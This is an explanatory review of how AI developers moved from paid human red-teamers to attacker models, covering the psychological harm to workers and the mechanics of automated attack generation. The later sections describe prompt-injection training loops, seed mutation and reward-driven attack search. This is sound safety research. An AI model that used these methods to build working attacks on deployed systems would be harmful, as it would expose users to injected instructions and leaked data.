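# What is lost when models replace people in writing harmful red-team material

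## What red-team material is and why models began to write it

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to American war games in which commanders assigned some of their own forces to play the enemy, red being the colour of the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. An attack on a language model is usually just text. A tester enters a prompt into the model being tested, called the target model, and reads the response. Red-team material consists of the prompts, conversations and abusive passages that people or models write for such tests, or for training the filters that catch harmful content.

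*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) gives a harmless example, in which the goal is to make an assistant urge daily exercise on a user who never asked about it. The attacker plants an instruction to do so in outside text that the assistant will read. The attack has worked if the assistant's answer urges daily exercise, which is easy to check. The procedure is the same when the goal is advice on fraud, but success is then much harder to judge.

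Even in this toy case, someone has to write the attack and someone has to judge the response. When the material will be used to train a filter, or when researchers want to know what a collection contains, someone also has to read and label the harmful text.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early collection in which Anthropic kept these jobs apart. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something bad. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Reviewers then read 1,000 conversations that other people had written, rated the success again and tagged each conversation with up to two of twenty topics.

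A developer can automate one of these jobs and leave people with the others. Pendse and colleagues contrast the red-teamer, who plays a malicious character and helps to create the harmful text, with the content moderator, who mainly observes it. When a model writes the attacks, people no longer have to play the character. If they still check the results, they probably have more harmful text to read, because a model can write far more than a crowd can.

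### Testing models and training safeguards

One of the two uses of red-team material is testing, in which developers run a set of prompts against the target model and count the harmful responses. Most public material exists for this purpose. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language-model safety and found that 112 (77.8%) were built only for evaluation.

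Training a safeguard takes more steps. Anthropic used its workers' choices between pairs of replies to build a preference model, a second model that scores how harmful a reply is. It used the scores to pick the least harmful of sixteen candidate replies. In a separate version, it used them to train the assistant by rewarding harmless answers. Firms can also build filters that block dangerous prompts or harmful responses. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, lists retraining and new filters among the ways firms respond when a test exposes a weakness.

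A gap in red-team material does different damage in testing and in training. When a test leaves out a kind of attack, the model is no worse for it, but the developer learns nothing about that attack and may mistake the lack of harmful replies for safety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) are careful to say that a test that draws no harmful replies is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases in the test. When training material leaves out a kind of attack, the safeguard has to generalise from similar examples, which sometimes works. When it doesn't, the weakness reaches users unless a better test catches it first. A developer who draws the tests and the training examples from the same collection is in the worst position, because the test leaves out the same attacks as the training material.

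Anthropic's collection had gaps of this kind. The target models had been trained partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for harmful code. Staff who probed the models informally also found types of attack that worked but are missing from the released data.

### From crowdworkers to models

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red-teaming as primarily "manual". In Anthropic's project, for example, 324 American crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks in eight months, with about 50 of them producing roughly 80% of the total. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Paying by the set rewards speed, and some workers reused one template repeatedly, changing only a word or two. The instructions sensibly encouraged people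 to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, but this may have steered the collection away from the worst subjects. Reviewers found child abuse, self-harm and terrorism among the less common topics.

Models were already writing attacks some months earlier in 2022, when Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, checked the replies for offensive content. Only 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but that was 18,444 questions. The researchers offered the method as a complement to manual testing. It also depended on manual work, because the classifier had learned what counts as offensive from conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots.

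Later projects also rely on human writing. Beutel and colleagues had a model turn Anthropic's existing set of human-written attacks into a list of goals for their own attacker. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tested its image generator, DALL-E 3. Human red-teamers found the weak spots, and GPT-4 then used their prompts as seeds, or starting examples, to write a larger set.

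By the end of 2024, models had only partly replaced people in writing publicly available datasets. Röttger and colleagues classed 70 of the 144 datasets they reviewed (48.6%) as hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 (20.6%) were written entirely by models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Models also contributed to many other datasets, which started with a few human-written prompts and used a model to generate more. New datasets increasingly reused material from older ones, with 10 of 43 doing so in 2023 and 34 of 59 in 2024. The review is only a rough guide to red-team material, because it also counts bias tests and multiple-choice questions and leaves out anything developers haven't released.

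Authorship is only one of the ways in which collections differ. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, set four widely used ones side by side, the first of them Anthropic's:

| Collection | Year | Contents | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 38,000 human-generated comparisons | What human raters prefer to avoid |
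| AdvBench | 2023 | 500 adversarial strings | Breaking the model's alignment or safety constraints |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 30,207 question-answer pairs | Getting past safeguards, and unsafe responses |
| HarmBench | 2024 | About 2,400 test cases | A standard list, including violence, hate and self-harm |

These are four different ideas of harm, and people who reuse the data tend to inherit them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them doctoral students. The ten who reused existing collections largely kept the definitions of harm that came with them, and rarely questioned them. They did notice repetition. One said that BeaverTails nominally covers more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries reword the same few, and another found AdvBench similarly redundant. So a model that expands an old collection starts from somebody's earlier decision about what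 harm is, and perhaps from fewer distinct examples than the stated number suggests. One practitioner who built datasets from scratch deliberately used both models and people, with models covering more topics and people adding nuance and rare cases.

### The reasons developers give

The first reason for using models was cost. Perez and colleagues open by saying that human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and diversity of test cases. Ganguli and colleagues call their own manual method "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale, and planned to compare it with automated ones.

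Time seems to have been a tighter limit than money. If Anthropic had paid the Mechanical Turk rate for every conversation, the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, which is little for an AI company. But at the pace of that collection, half a million attacks would have taken more than eight years. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Perez and colleagues generated single questions while Anthropic's workers held whole conversations, but it still explains why developers talk so much about scale.

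Ofcom also calls human red-teaming at scale slow and expensive, and considers automation most useful when a firm wants to test for a wide range of harms. It discusses distress separately, among the method's limitations. Its hypothetical exercise on eating-disorder content connects the two, because the firm protects its team partly by having automated tools review the outputs. People still write the first prompts, and a language model then produces variations until there are 10,000. Ofcom estimates that the exercise would take 143 person-days even with this help.

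At OpenAI, Ahmad and colleagues come closer to giving worker protection as a reason in its own right. They list cost, time and psychological harm to participants among the limits of human red-teaming, and suggest that automation can ease some of these by directing human effort to the most valuable areas and "minimizing the time spent reviewing undesirable content". *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, is the most direct. It says that researchers turned to automated red-teaming, in which a model writes the attacks, both to scale up the work and to protect people from overexposure to harmful content.

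More recently, practitioners have again cited scale. Two of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed explained why they automate the judging. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for hired readers, and the other said that human evaluators were hard to recruit at all. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announces a model trained to attack the company's other models, and cites the problem that current approaches are "not scalable, creating a bottleneck".

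Protecting workers is a real motive, but seldom the only one, and none of these texts presents it alone. Ofcom, like Ahmad and colleagues, connects protection mainly with reviewing harmful content, but the argument from cost and scale applies at least as strongly to writing it. A developer who mainly wanted to protect people would automate the most distressing tasks first and might keep human authors for the rest, whereas one who wants volume will automate all the writing, with any relief for workers as a by-product.

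Something may be lost at several points when a model replaces people. The model may look for a narrower range of harms than people would, word its attacks in ways no real abuser would, or settle on a few strategies that work. It may miss what a phrase means to a particular community, and a model that judges the responses may get them wrong. The human record used as a baseline for measuring these losses has its own faults at nearly all of these points. Anthropic's workers never tried harmful code, and some reused templates. They all lived in the United States, and 94 of the 115 who answered a survey described themselves as white. When several people rated how well the same attacks had succeeded, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

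## What the work does to people, and what automation takes off them

A red-teamer testing whether a model will produce racist propaganda may have to write as a white supremacist would, using coded language, and keep trying until the model complies. The red-teamer then reports what the model produced and starts the next attempt. Pendse and colleagues call this cycle "interactional labor" and argue that it can hurt people in ways that reading alone does not. How much an attacker model protects people therefore depends on whether the writing or the reading does more harm.

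### Why writing attacks may hurt differently

The explanation starts with how people see themselves. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt or shame people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. A related theory holds that people suffer when they seem to fall short of the person they think they ought to be. A moderator can blame a vile post on its author, but a red-teamer wrote half of the conversation and may start to wonder what sort of person is good at this. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that the better red-teamers were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves.

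Most of the supporting evidence comes from other occupations. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. This comparison separates the effect of taking part in violence from that of witnessing it. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. Actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in themselves.

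But red-teamers know they aren't harming anyone. Pendse and colleagues respond to this difference by citing a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner for wrong answers. The participants showed bodily signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. When the learner communicated only by text, the stress was weaker but still above the baseline. Typing to a chatbot most resembles the text version, so the experiment supports a milder form of the argument.

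*When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse and colleagues, contains no new measurements. The firmest numbers it cites come from a survey of 188 moderators, 93.1% of whom had moderate to severe distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be more distressed. For red-teamers, the paper relies on Zhang's research and on press accounts, including a *Boston Globe* essay by two people who had done the work. Red-teamers in these sources describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (a state of constant alertness). These accounts show that the work has hurt some people, but not what proportion. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who could choose their own topics, felt positive about the task.

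### The KAIST experiment

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured people's state of mind before and after a red-teaming session. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, which they call by the derogatory term *jibangdae*, and the prejudice affects people in hiring, dating and marriage. Each participant tried to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express that prejudice, often by adapting scenes from their own life.

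The researchers excluded seven people who showed possible signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance, from the 117 who expressed interest, and told those seven where to find counselling. The 20 people they chose had a short lesson on AI bias and red-teaming and filled in psychological questionnaires. They then attacked the chatbot for 45 minutes, filled in the questionnaires again, and finished with a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing. Researchers with training in counselling watched for distress, and anyone could stop early and still receive the full payment of $38 for two hours or more.

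The group made 82 attempts. By the participants' own ratings, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were too ambiguous to call. The questionnaires showed these changes:

| Measure | Change after the session | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
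| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large. Collective self-esteem covers how people value a group they belong to and how they think others value it.

The rises in distress and negative emotions are too large to put down to chance. The evidence for a fall in collective self-esteem is much weaker. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing six scales at once. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly, but in a group of 20 a change that small could easily be chance. A finding of "no significant change" does not prove that the session left people's view of themselves intact.

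Some participants reacted worse than the averages suggest, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. One had a pounding heartbeat and began to accept the chatbot's insults, and others felt shame or feared for their future. No participant later reported lasting distress, but Kim and colleagues did not repeat the questionnaires after the day of the session.

Most participants were nonetheless glad to have taken part, and fourteen found 45 minutes too short. In the interviews, people described pride in a successful attack, sometimes along with hurt, and a sense of agency from doing something to protect others like them. Kim and colleagues suggest that this helped shield participants' self-esteem. This is plausible, but the evidence for agency comes only from interviews, and the participants had volunteered and had just had a lesson that presented red-teaming as a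 way to make AI safer.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of writing the prompts from the effect of reading the replies. That would have required a second group that only read the chatbot's replies. Isolating the effect of attacking one's own group would have required a third group that worked on prejudice against somebody else. The interviews suggest that writing and reading each caused distress. One participant failed at every attack, and so never drew out the discrimination the task called for, but still felt ashamed of having tried to make ChatGPT agree that a *jibangdae* student was inferior. Another felt guilty about inventing experiences for the prompts. Others were hurt mainly by what they read, and one said that the chatbot's answers felt like the whole world speaking.

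It is also hard to know how the figures would apply to ordinary red-teaming. Screening out people with signs of trauma probably reduced the effects, while asking participants to provoke insults against their own group probably increased them.

### Evidence from paid workers

The KAIST participants did this once, with a psychologist available. People who write harmful prompts for a living may do it day after day, and Pendse and colleagues note that many are contractors without employer health benefits.

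The best-known account of distress in this industry is *TIME* magazine's 2023 report on Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. They did not write attacks, so their experience is evidence about the effects of reading harmful material. People may well still have to do that reading when models write the attacks.

Evidence about how writing harmful material affects people comes largely from a lawsuit against Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, partly through a platform called Outlier. All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month* reports that six Outlier workers sued in January 2025, alleging that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse, including child abuse, without adequate psychological support. Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, a commentary by a law firm that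 advises employers, gives more detail on the case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*. The workers describe hours-long conversations that took all their concentration because the model kept asking follow-up questions about the disturbing scenario. They say they developed PTSD, depression and anxiety, and accuse the company of negligence. They also claim moral injury, the concept that Pendse and colleagues apply to red-teaming.

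Another suit against the company has led to a settlement. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in December 2024, arguing that Scale wrongly classed its workers as independent contractors and so denied them rights such as overtime pay. The complaint also alleged that workers had too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). A San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement fund, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees. The settlement resolves wage claims, and Scale denied liability. King & Siegel mentions the suit over disturbing prompts only as a separate case and gives no outcome, so that suit's claims of psychological injury are still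 allegations.

Many of the wider complaints about this work concern pay and control. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes lower pay for overtime. It draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom trained language models through tasks such as writing prompts or rating outputs. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reported allegations that advertising trackers ran while Outlier freelancers worked. None of this measures psychological harm, but it affects how well people can protect themselves, because contractors who depend on getting more tasks are badly placed to turn any down. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that permanent staff may not be free to refuse either, although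 theirs is an essay and doesn't rest on a particular empirical study.

### What an attacker model removes, and what it leaves

When a model writes the attacks, nobody has to impersonate a bigot or search painful memories for material. If moral injury is the main danger, this is a real gain and may be the best argument for automating the writing.

People may still have to read what the models produce. At a minute each, someone would need about 307 hours to read the 18,444 offensive replies that Perez and colleagues collected, some twenty times as long as the whole KAIST group spent attacking chatbots. Checking only one in twenty would take about 15 hours, roughly the KAIST total. The amount of reading that automation saves therefore depends on how far the developer is willing to trust the judge model, and somebody has to read harmful text to find out whether that trust is justified.

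The cases that reach people may also be harder. A sensible developer would let the judge model settle the obvious cases and send people the doubtful ones. KAIST participants found doubtful replies especially difficult because they had to decide whether a reply was harmful or merely painful to read. When a reply cited statistics, some were unsure whether to call it discriminatory and felt helpless.

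Something similar may happen to the writing that remains. Pendse and colleagues expect people to be left with the attacks that automated methods handle badly because the methods' training data has few examples of them, and they warn that this material could be more extreme than what red-teamers see today. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift in crowdwork, where automating routine labelling has left people with more hate speech, trauma-related data and simulated abuse. The first claim is a forecast and the second summarizes earlier literature, and neither group measured how distress changed. The mechanism is plausible, though. Automation could reduce the total amount of harmful work while making each remaining hour worse, and a firm that counted only hours would miss the worsening.

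Workers also lose income when the tasks disappear. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some crowdworkers were wary even of filters that would hide sensitive tasks from them, because they would have fewer tasks to choose from. They preferred to read a warning and decide case by case, though one worker in the study put mental health ahead of the lost work. Replacing workers with an attacker model removes that choice, and those who wanted it would not necessarily see its removal as protection.

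The loss of influence is harder to assess. People who write attacks have a small say in what the developer looks for. Kim and colleagues' participants objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised its victims to try harder, which an outsider might have judged harmless. Some of them accepted the hurt as part of making AI fairer. But this influence is easy to exaggerate, and a crowdworker who never learns what became of a prompt has little of it to lose. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies seldom explain how they decide what counts as harmful, and warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can become merely transactional.

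### Protecting people who still write

A developer can also keep human authors and try to make the work safer. The most obvious step is to tell people what they are about to see. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian and colleagues held one-hour design sessions with 15 people who set crowdwork tasks, 11 crowdworkers and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms. The researchers met each participant separately, so that workers could speak freely, and showed them all mock-ups of warnings, filters and opt-outs.

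Workers wanted specific warnings. Many task designers feared that these would put people off, although some said they would give one anyway. The groups also didn't share a definition of "sensitive". One task designer thought it meant private information about workers, while another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. One worker described an upsetting task that had no warning, presumably because its designer had seen nothing sensitive in it.

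Opt-outs have a similar weakness. In one mock-up, the platform asked new workers whether they would accept sensitive tasks, but warned that those who said no might still see such material. A platform representative said this would give the company "some cover". Opt-outs also assume that people know their limits in advance. One worker had to watch a scene of injury to learn that they couldn't tolerate such scenes, and others had become so used to harmful material that they might no longer notice its effect on them.

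This makes the freedom to stop halfway at least as important as the warning. One worker became distressed partway through a task and felt they had to finish. Several workers thought that people who leave because of the content should receive part of the fee, and at least one task designer agreed, since the unfinished work would still be useful. The KAIST researchers guaranteed full pay to participants who stopped early, and one asked to stop ten minutes early.

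Workers and task designers were far apart on pay. One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and several suggested $30 to $50. A task designer proposed that platforms charge 2–5% more for harmful tasks. Even if workers received all of that, it would add at most 63 cents to an hourly wage of $12.50. Another designer objected that higher pay might attract people who should stay away. That is a serious worry, but low pay hardly solves it, because people who need money will take badly paid tasks too. One platform representative had the better idea of letting workers answer several extra harmless questions in place of a harmful one, though this would work only on platforms with enough harmless questions.

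Platforms already have some protections. Prolific, which researchers use to recruit participants, lets task designers mark a study as sensitive, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk lets them restrict adult content to workers with a special qualification. How well either works is unclear. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers and found no shared standard for when or how to warn people. Many relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, and learned that a task had hurt someone only from indirect signs after it was over.

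Screening is stricter, and the KAIST study shows how a firm might do it. But a questionnaire that excludes people with symptoms of trauma may exclude some of those who know a particular harm best, and on a commercial platform it would also deny income to everyone it excludes. One platform representative suggested giving self-harm tasks only to people whose jobs had prepared them for such material, which would narrow the range of testers further.

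Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other occupations. They draw on research on social workers for the advice to vary each person's cases, which for red-teamers would mean rotating between projects. Actors use "de-roling" routines to leave a character behind, and red-teamers could do something similar by attacking models under a separate username and talking the session over with colleagues afterwards. Conflict photographers learn to treat disturbing images like radiation and track their exposure. These proposals are sensible and mostly inexpensive, but the case for using them in red-teaming rests on analogy with these other occupations.

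The evidence on counselling is mixed even among content moderators. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employer made mental health services available. Those who used the services were not significantly less distressed than the rest. Counselling may still help, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. In other studies, moderators gave reasons for avoiding counselling, including fear of traumatising the counsellor and suspicion that their employer would hear what they said.

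Some of the better-tested tools for moderators don't transfer to writing. For example, showing images in greyscale can reduce the strain on reviewers without worsening their judgement, but it is hard to see an equivalent for someone writing a paragraph of abuse.

The KAIST study also does not show which protections work, because Kim and colleagues used screening, a time limit, monitoring, a breathing exercise and a debriefing together and did not compare them. Distress rose despite the first three. The breathing exercise and the debriefing came after the second set of questionnaires, so the study could not measure whether they helped. Kim and colleagues call for randomised trials of protective measures and for studies that follow people over time. Participants in their study succeeded only when the chatbot insulted them, and they propose counting a safe reply as an achievement for the red-teamer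 too, which would take almost no effort.

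## How a model writes red-team material, step by step

Automated red-teaming runs in a cycle. A person gives the attacker model instructions, and perhaps some seeds, and the attacker drafts a batch of attacks. The target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. A program then keeps the highest-scoring drafts, which can serve as finished test cases, seeds for the next batch or examples for training the attacker further. People decide what the attacks are about and what earns a high score.

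Perez and colleagues used the simplest version of this cycle to generate their half a million questions. They gave a language model called Gopher a single line introducing a list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued the list. The classifier then estimated the probability that each of the chatbot's answers was offensive.

Human choices shaped every step. The researchers chose to look for offensive language, so their test would have missed a polite answer containing dangerous medical advice. They threw away any draft without a question mark, which excluded attacks made only of statements. They also chose the classifier, the number of drafts and the score that counted as offensive.

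The researchers tested for a different harm by changing two of these choices. They rewrote the instruction to ask for questions about phone numbers and replaced the classifier with a simple text pattern. They found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

### Four ways to produce the drafts

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts automated methods by what guidance about harm they give the attacker, how many attacker agents they use, and whether they train the attacker. Most of these methods use one or more of four kinds of algorithm: plain prompting, mutation of seeds, reinforcement learning, and agents that hold whole conversations.

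Plain prompting varies the instruction without changing the attacker model. The instruction may include examples to imitate or a persona to write as. This method takes little compute and produces varied drafts, but most of them fail.

In mutation, a model changes an existing attack, and a program keeps the new version if it works better. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) took their starting attacks from sources such as vulnerability databases and academic papers. A model then changed the wording, sentence structure and context, and the program dropped versions that were redundant or had little effect.

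Perez and colleagues tried something similar, putting five earlier questions into the instruction as examples. Their program was about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question whose answer had scored 0.9 for offensiveness as one whose answer had scored 0.1. The method roughly doubled the share of offensive replies.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. After each batch of attacks, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write attacks like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write ones like the rest.

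An attacker model that holds a conversation can also react to the target's replies. Perez and colleagues had the attacker and the target chatbot take turns, with up to eight messages each, and told the attacker to provoke the target subtly. Offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on, which single-question tests could not have revealed.

OpenAI's GPT-Red has more freedom. It can try a draft on the target, read what happened, edit the draft and try again before submitting a final version. One round of its training goes like this:

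1. The program picks an ordinary task for the target, such as dealing with email, and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. It lets the attacker edit one piece of outside text that the target will read, perhaps the body of an email.
3. The attacker experiments and submits its attack. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
4. The target carries on with its task, now with the attack in place.
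5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Training then updates both models.

OpenAI's staff still chose the kinds of goal and the places where an attacker may insert text. When the goal is to draw out content that OpenAI's policies forbid, a filter also rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. The filter makes the material more realistic, but somebody had to decide what a plausible user sounds like.

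### The reward and the penalty

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the quantity that reinforcement learning usually tries to maximise in this work. It is the expected reward minus a penalty:

E[R(y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the attacker in training, y is the target's answer to one of its attacks, and R(y) is the judge's score for that answer. E is the average over the attacker's attacks and the target's answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a language model that stays fixed during training. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the attacker differs from the reference model, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

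The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's probability of writing an attack to the reference model's, averaged over the attacker's own output. If the attacker is ten times as likely as the reference model to write each of its attacks, the divergence is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. An attacker that produces gibberish incurs a large penalty, because the reference model would almost never write it. The penalty also increases if the attacker writes the same sentence every time, because the reference model spreads its probability over many sentences.

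Perez and colleagues used a version of this formula. If the classifier gave an answer a probability r of being offensive, the reward was −log(1 − r), which is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A draft without a question mark earned −3. Their reference model was a copy of Gopher that they had already trained on successful questions. They weighted the penalty by α and the rest by 1 − α, which corresponds to a β of α/(1 − α), and they tried three values of α. Their results show what happens as the penalty weakens:

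| How the attacker wrote its questions | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Prompting with earlier successes | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary training on earlier successes | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

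With the weakest penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer.

### Why training for success makes attacks alike

The reward scores each attack separately, so a thousand copies of one successful attack get the same total reward as a thousand different, equally successful attacks. Without a penalty, the best policy is to repeat whatever scores highest. With the penalty, the ideal attacker writes each attack with probability proportional to π_ref × e^(R/β), where π_ref here is the probability that the reference model would write that attack.

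Suppose two attacks start out equally likely and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. The ideal attacker writes the better one 1.8 times as often as the other when β is 0.5, and about 400 times as often when β is 0.05, although the other attack still works well.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker three times with success as the only reward. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between attacks with the same goal, after a model had converted each attack into a list of numbers. By the end, the attackers' success rates had risen sharply, but they had kept only 61% to 63% of their original diversity.

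*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), also by Tava, looks for where in the cycle the narrowing begins. The attacker wrote sixteen attacks for each harmful request, and each attack scored 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The training algorithm compared each score with the average for its group of sixteen. If four attacks worked, each success got a training weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all sixteen worked, or none did, the group had no effect on training.

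Tava re-examined 72 updates from the three earlier runs. In every one, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike than the batch as a whole. Each update therefore pulled the attacker towards a narrower group of attacks, and the updated attacker wrote the next batch. In one new run, 83–88% of the attacks eventually began with the same four words. Late in the run, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, but attacks with other openings, which the attacker had largely stopped writing, still succeeded 52% of the time.

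Tava ran each condition only once and did not test a different reward, so the explanation is probable but not proven. It fits the mathematics and OpenAI's 2024 remark that automated red-teamers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work.

Researchers have tried to prevent the narrowing by changing what training rewards. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* adds a reward for novelty. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to write attacks in proportion to their reward, so the attacks that earned 0.9 and 0.6 in the example above would appear in a ratio of three to two. This keeps the weaker attack in use but somewhat lowers average success.

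Another approach is to keep changing the target. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically gives the target more safety training, so that old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. It reports a relative gain of more than 400 times on one measure of attack success, though a gain that large is possible only if the earlier methods scored below 0.25%.

Tava's results are less encouraging. After twelve updates, the attacker had lost half its diversity against a fixed target and 11% against a target that was also learning. After 24 updates, both attackers had lost nearly half. Each of the target's updates was small, however, so heavier retraining might preserve more diversity.

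OpenAI found that an attacker training against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and that training against many targets helped. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on another, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness. OpenAI also claims that the finished GPT-Red shows strong diversity within a single task, but its staff judged this by looking at examples and did not measure it.

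### Rainbow Teaming's grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem differently in *Rainbow Teaming*. They don't train the attacker. Their program stores attacks in a grid of ten types of harm by ten styles of attack and keeps the best attack it has found for each cell, so attacks compete only with others of the same kind.

A grid with two types of harm and three styles is enough to show how this works. Suppose it starts with four attacks, labelled A to D:

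| | Role play | Slang | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A | B | Empty |
| Criminal planning | C | Empty | D |

The program picks a stored attack at random, say C, and a cell to aim for, say fraud with misspellings. A model rewrites C in two steps, first changing the type of harm and then the style. The result, E, goes to the target. The cell is empty, so E takes it. Next the program picks D and aims for fraud with role play, which produces F. That cell already holds A, so a judge model compares the target's answers to A and F and decides which is more unsafe. Here F wins:

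| | Role play | Slang | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | F | B | E |
| Criminal planning | C | Empty | D |

Attack B may be the weakest in the grid, but it stays because the search has found no better attack for fraud with slang. Samvelyan and colleagues' program also targets cells with weak attacks more often. Borrowing from other cells helps because an attack that works for one harm may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when the researchers made it start from scratch each time or change attacks only within their own cell.

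After 2,000 rounds against one version of Meta's Llama 2, about 92% of the attacks in the grid succeeded. The grid alone did not guarantee variety, because almost the same text can fit several cells. So the researchers added a filter that rejected about 24% of new versions for being too similar to the attacks they came from. Without this filter, the trade-off between success and diversity returned, with success rising to 99% and a standard score for overlapping wording rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

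Samvelyan and colleagues also paired 1,200 of the attacks with safe refusals, trained the Llama model on these pairs and tested it on 300 attacks they had held back. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new attacks succeeded. The held-back attacks, which came from the same search as the training examples, had made the model look much safer than it was.

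People had done much of the creative work before the search began. They chose the ten harms and the ten styles, and for each style they wrote examples showing the model how to rewrite an attack. The program could start without seed attacks, but it had no cell for a harm that nobody had listed.

### OpenAI's two-step method

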